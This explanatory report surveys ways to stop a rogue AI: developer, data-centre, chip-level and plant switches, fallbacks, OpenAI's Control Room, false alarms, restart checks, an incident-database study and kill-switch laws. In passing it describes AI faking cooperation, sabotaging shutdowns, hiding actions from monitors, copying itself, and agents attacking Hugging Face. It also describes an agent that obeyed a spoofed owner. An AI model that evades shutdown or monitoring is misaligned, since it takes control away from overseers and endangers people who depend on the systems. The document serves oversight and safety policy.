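The developer can stop every copy of a model that it hosts, or only the copies working for one account, but it can't stop copies that have been downloaded or stolen. A data centre operator can stop any developer's model, but only on the operator's own machines.

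A switch could also be built into the AI chip itself. Perez cites a 2025 proposal by James Petrie in which a chip works only while it has a valid, digitally signed licence. This could stop a stolen model even if nobody knew which building it was in, but a chip can't easily distinguish a rogue AI from a program that turns doctors' dictation into notes. If each licence lasts a day, a rogue AI could keep running for up to a day after officials stop renewing it. Shortening licences to a minute would reduce that delay, but any fault in the licensing service that lasted longer than a minute would then stop every chip.

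At the plant, a switch disconnects the AI from the equipment and puts a simple controller or the staff in charge. The AI keeps running elsewhere, but the plant no longer depends on it.

The entries in this table are general judgements, since nobody has tested all four against the same AI.

| Switch | Reach | Speed after a decision | Selectivity | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every copy the developer hosts | Seconds to minutes | High if the developer knows which account to close | Every customer loses the model |
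| Data centre | One account, server, hall or site | Minutes for a server, hours for an orderly closure | Depends on whether the operator can tell customers apart | Hospitals in the same building lose their records |
| Chip | Every chip built with the switch | Up to the length of a licence | Low | Unrelated AI services stop together |
| Plant | One plant | Seconds | High | The fallback doesn't work |

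Officials will usually want to use the plant switches before the developer's switch. Disconnecting the plants first moves any that depend on the AI to their fallbacks before it stops, and takes away its control of any it is threatening. The gap should be short, because the AI may notice the disconnections and react. A suspected dead-man's switch complicates this order, since a disconnection might trigger it.

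### Safe for an AI, dangerous for a pump

Perez uses an escalator and a chemical plant to show how much the right way to stop a machine can vary. Stopping an escalator is nearly always safe, but abruptly stopping a chemical plant can cause an explosion or a toxic leak, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. American law assigns a chemical plant's emergency shutdown to qualified operators. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

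A safe state is the condition equipment should reach when something goes wrong, and engineers choose it separately for each part. In a power plant, a fuel valve might close when its control signal fails, while a cooling-water valve might open.

A rogue AI is safe when it is off, but a pump that supplies a hospital should usually keep running. If an engineer puts both on the same switch, operators can't shut down the AI without also stopping the pump.

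Suppose an AI must request permission from a server every minute to keep running, and stops if it gets no answer. If the server is down 0.1% of the time, the AI will be stopped for almost nine hours a year. A research laboratory can tolerate that. But if a town's water pumps stopped whenever the AI did, the town would have to rely on its water tower until the server came back, and a patient whose ventilator stopped would have only minutes to live.

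The better design applies the "off" default only to the AI's permission to send commands. When that permission lapses, the pump's own controller continues with the last safe target, and an alarm alerts an operator, who usually has some hours to take over.

Staff can also remove an AI in stages. With the model that schedules power plants, engineers could first take away its ability to send commands, while still letting it write schedules for them to check. Perez notes that a halted AI leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, so the engineers would have to find and cancel those too. The dispatchers would then start the older software and compare its schedule with the model's. Once the older schedule looked workable, the developer would stop the model.

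None of these steps requires the model's cooperation, which a rogue AI might fake. If officials thought the danger was too great for a staged removal, they could have the developer stop the model at once. The dispatchers would then have until midnight to produce a schedule without it.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a kill switch for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's model training and testing jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

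凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a training job. Monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

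An agent that writes 60 tokens a second could produce about 2,100 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for many commands. But OpenAI needed four days in July to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A faster kill switch would have done little during that time, because nobody yet knew which job to stop.

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software blocks all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. This default is sensible for research, where a pause delays work and costs money, but it would be a poor one for a hospital if the hospital's equipment stopped along with the model.

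As of November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company was extending it to other research. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate arrangements, which 凤凰网 describes only briefly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes other layers of protection, including restricted environments for models in research and close monitoring of the models that staff use. Control Room is good evidence that a developer can build a fast switch for jobs on its own machines. It has not had to move a hospital or a grid company to a fallback, because no such service depends on a research job.

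### Hesitation and false alarms

People often fail to use a stop that is right beside them. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Trained people hesitate too. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but do so in only about 3% of such cases.

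Making a switch easier to use also makes false alarms more likely. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters could press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

False alarms could greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose hospitals and utilities use 20,000 AI agents, and a monitor has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly flagging each agent on any given day. That produces about 73 false alarms a year. If one agent goes rogue every five years, staff will deal with about 365 false alarms for each real one, and they may well start to ignore the alarms.

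The automatic response to an alarm should therefore be something a hospital can tolerate 73 times a year, such as suspending one agent's commands while a nurse takes over its task. Closing a data centre should require more evidence and a person's decision. Gradual misbehaviour needs a different alarm. Perez cites research on agents that go wrong through small, reasonable-looking steps, none of which would justify a stop on its own. In one study, a simple monitor that looked at the whole sequence caught about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps in advance.

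### Who can press it

A criminal who took over a kill switch could shut down the services that depend on the AI. A switch that covered every hospital in a country would be a more attractive target than any one hospital, which is a reason to give each region its own switch.

An agent may also obey the wrong person. In a case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The digital signatures in the ShutdownMod experiment address this problem, but only if the owner keeps the signing key safe.

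Requiring two people to approve a stop protects against one stolen key or one rash official, but it slows down a necessary stop. Suppose each keyholder has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. If two named keyholders must both approve, the chance of a timely stop is 81%. If any two of four can approve, the chance is 99.6%. Both figures would be lower in a crisis that cut off all four keyholders' phones at once.

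The person who notices a danger often lacks the power to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. A hospital could similarly let a nurse who noticed strange doses ask for its AI's removal, and let a duty manager order it without first calling the developer.

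### Checks before a restart

After a shutdown, officials have to decide separately when to restart the service and when to restart the AI. The service can resume on its fallback as soon as staff trust the equipment, while the AI can stay off until the investigation ends.

Before staff reconnect a plant to other networks, they should know how the AI got in or what went wrong with it. They also need to replace the passwords it could have used, rebuild infected controllers from clean copies, and compare the readings on their screens with the physical gauges. If they bring an AI back, they can allow it only to read data at first, then give it limited control after some weeks without trouble. The fallback should stay staffed throughout.

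Someone outside the company may want proof that the old AI is gone. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Perez points out that an outsider can't easily confirm such a deletion, because people can copy a model's weights quickly. A sworn statement would be even less reassuring if the AI might have copied itself without the company's knowledge.

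Returning a system to service after a safety shutdown can take a long time. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software. If investigators needed 20 months to clear an AI model, a fallback that could last three months would run out long before they finished.

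Anthropic restored its two withdrawn models in stages within three weeks, but Perez finds that existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to restart it.

### How often people stop a harmful AI

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop the method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez fixed the questions in advance, resolved disagreements by set rules and personally decided the hard cases. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

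In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the AI. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as stopping it. Institutions made most of the 241 stops, usually when a company withdrew its own product or an agency or court issued an order. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch.

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340, somebody had a way to stop the AI and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. But technology was missing in most cases involving AI agents that act with little supervision (30 of 35) and in most cases involving physical harm (51 of 64).

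The 80% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop dangerous AIs, because a switch that works early may prevent the harm and make the incident less likely to reach the database. The database also consists mostly of deepfakes, misinformation and biased decisions. Only two of its 1,213 incidents, including one in which a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, involved anything like an AI resisting a stop.

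The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the AI in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. The count of missing legal powers depends heavily on a decision to treat deepfakes as a legal problem rather than a technical one.

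For life-critical systems, the small group of agents and physical harms is the most relevant part. It suggests that giving officials more legal power wouldn't be enough, because someone would also have to build the switches.

### Do the laws plan for dependent services?

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which would be unlikely to cover waterworks. Of the seven, only those of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide a way to stop an AI system while it is running. The others mainly let authorities suspend a service or make a company stop distribution.

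The table compares five laws and bills on whether they prepare for the people who depend on the AI.

| Law or bill | Status | Stop provision | Provision for dependent services |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers must be able to carry out a "full shutdown" | Developers must consider disruption to critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | High-risk systems need a stop button or similar procedure | The system must halt "in a safe state" |
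| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In force | Government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life | None specific, but a company can refuse for good cause |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Enacted in 2025 | Risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure | Depends on what the company writes in its policy |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In committee in late November 2026 | Large developers must be able to stop their models, and the government can order them to | Officials must consider moving operations to a backup |

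The EU AI Act's requirement for a stop button comes closest to the engineering idea of a safe state. The Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But Perez finds that the law doesn't settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. The button is for the system's users, and no public authority has the power to press it. The European Commission can separately make a developer withdraw a general-purpose model, which would affect everyone who uses the model, however safe their own stop buttons were. The duty to provide the button was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as water and electricity.

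The head of any central government agency can invoke South Korea's provision, which dates from 2020. Perez doubts that a power spread so widely, with no organisation behind it, could work in a real emergency. A hospital with no fallback would presumably argue that it had good cause to refuse, so the law might protect patients by leaving the AI running. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system but funds research into how an emergency shutdown could work.

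Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibility of any national law in the survey.

Montana places the duty on the company that uses the AI to run the infrastructure, which is also the company that could build a fallback. But unless someone regularly runs the plant without the AI, a policy can become another plan that exists only on paper.

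SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure would have applied to the developer, who may not know which waterworks use its model. California's later frontier AI law, SB 53, has no binding stop requirement.

Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. A proposed amendment concerns data centres rather than models, so a shutdown would put every customer with records in the building at risk, even those that use no AI.

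### The American bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Lieu called it "urgent, common sense legislation" for an AI that has escaped its guardrails (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). He wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

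The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering such a system to others. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, suspend particular accounts, cut off users or shut the system down.

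When writing the rules, the department must consider requiring graduated responses, including slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, and moving an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The department must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These are the clearest references to dependent services in any of the five texts. However, the department would still comply if it considered a backup requirement and decided against it.

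The duty to consider infrastructure also applies only to the rules. If the department decides that a serious incident has occurred, it can order the developer to act in proportion to the incident's "nature and immediacy". The developer must then tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. A grid company could therefore get its first warning after the order has gone out. The developer can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and nobody has to consult the grid company. The bill sets no conditions for restarting the model, though it requires the developer to preserve the weights and records that investigators would need.

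The bill's definition of an incident covers an AI that sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. It also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, but it excludes structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill that followed might not have covered it.

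Homeland Security's orders would also go to the AI company, which couldn't switch off a rogue AI running on a downloaded model in a rented data centre. Homeland Security would need power over the data centre instead, and the waterworks would still need its own switch.

### Should switches be compulsory?

A kill switch must be installed before the emergency in which it is needed, but a company has little reason to install one if most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The incidents involving AI agents also support installing switches in advance, since the technology was usually what was missing. OpenAI's system suggests that a large developer could build one.

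Without a law, governments may also use powers designed for other purposes. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, and Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. A law could require the government to present evidence, warn the services that depend on the model and allow an appeal.

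That episode also supports the opponents of compulsory switches. A government with an easy way to turn off a model might use it against a company it dislikes, or use it too early, on poor evidence. The more central the switch, the more damage an intruder or a software fault could cause through it. Managers who trusted a developer's switch too much might stop maintaining their own fallbacks. A broad shutdown could also disable AI systems that were helping to fight the rogue one, as some players in the RAND exercise feared.

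These objections are strongest against a chip-level switch, which would affect the most machines and be the least able to distinguish between them. They also apply to a developer's switch, though with less force if the switch can close individual accounts and officials know which essential services use the model.

These risks barely apply to a switch at the plant. An intruder who controlled it could affect only that plant, and a government couldn't use it to silence a company. It would also help with ordinary faults, which are far more common than rogue AI. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a way of stopping an AI at each place where somebody can halt it, along with fallbacks that don't rely on AI in case the stop fails. For life-critical systems, it makes sense to begin that duty at the plant. The plant's switch wouldn't stop the AI elsewhere, but it would leave officials freer to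 use the developer's switch or the data centre's. An inspector could test the plant's switch by pressing it on a quiet night and checking that the water kept flowing.
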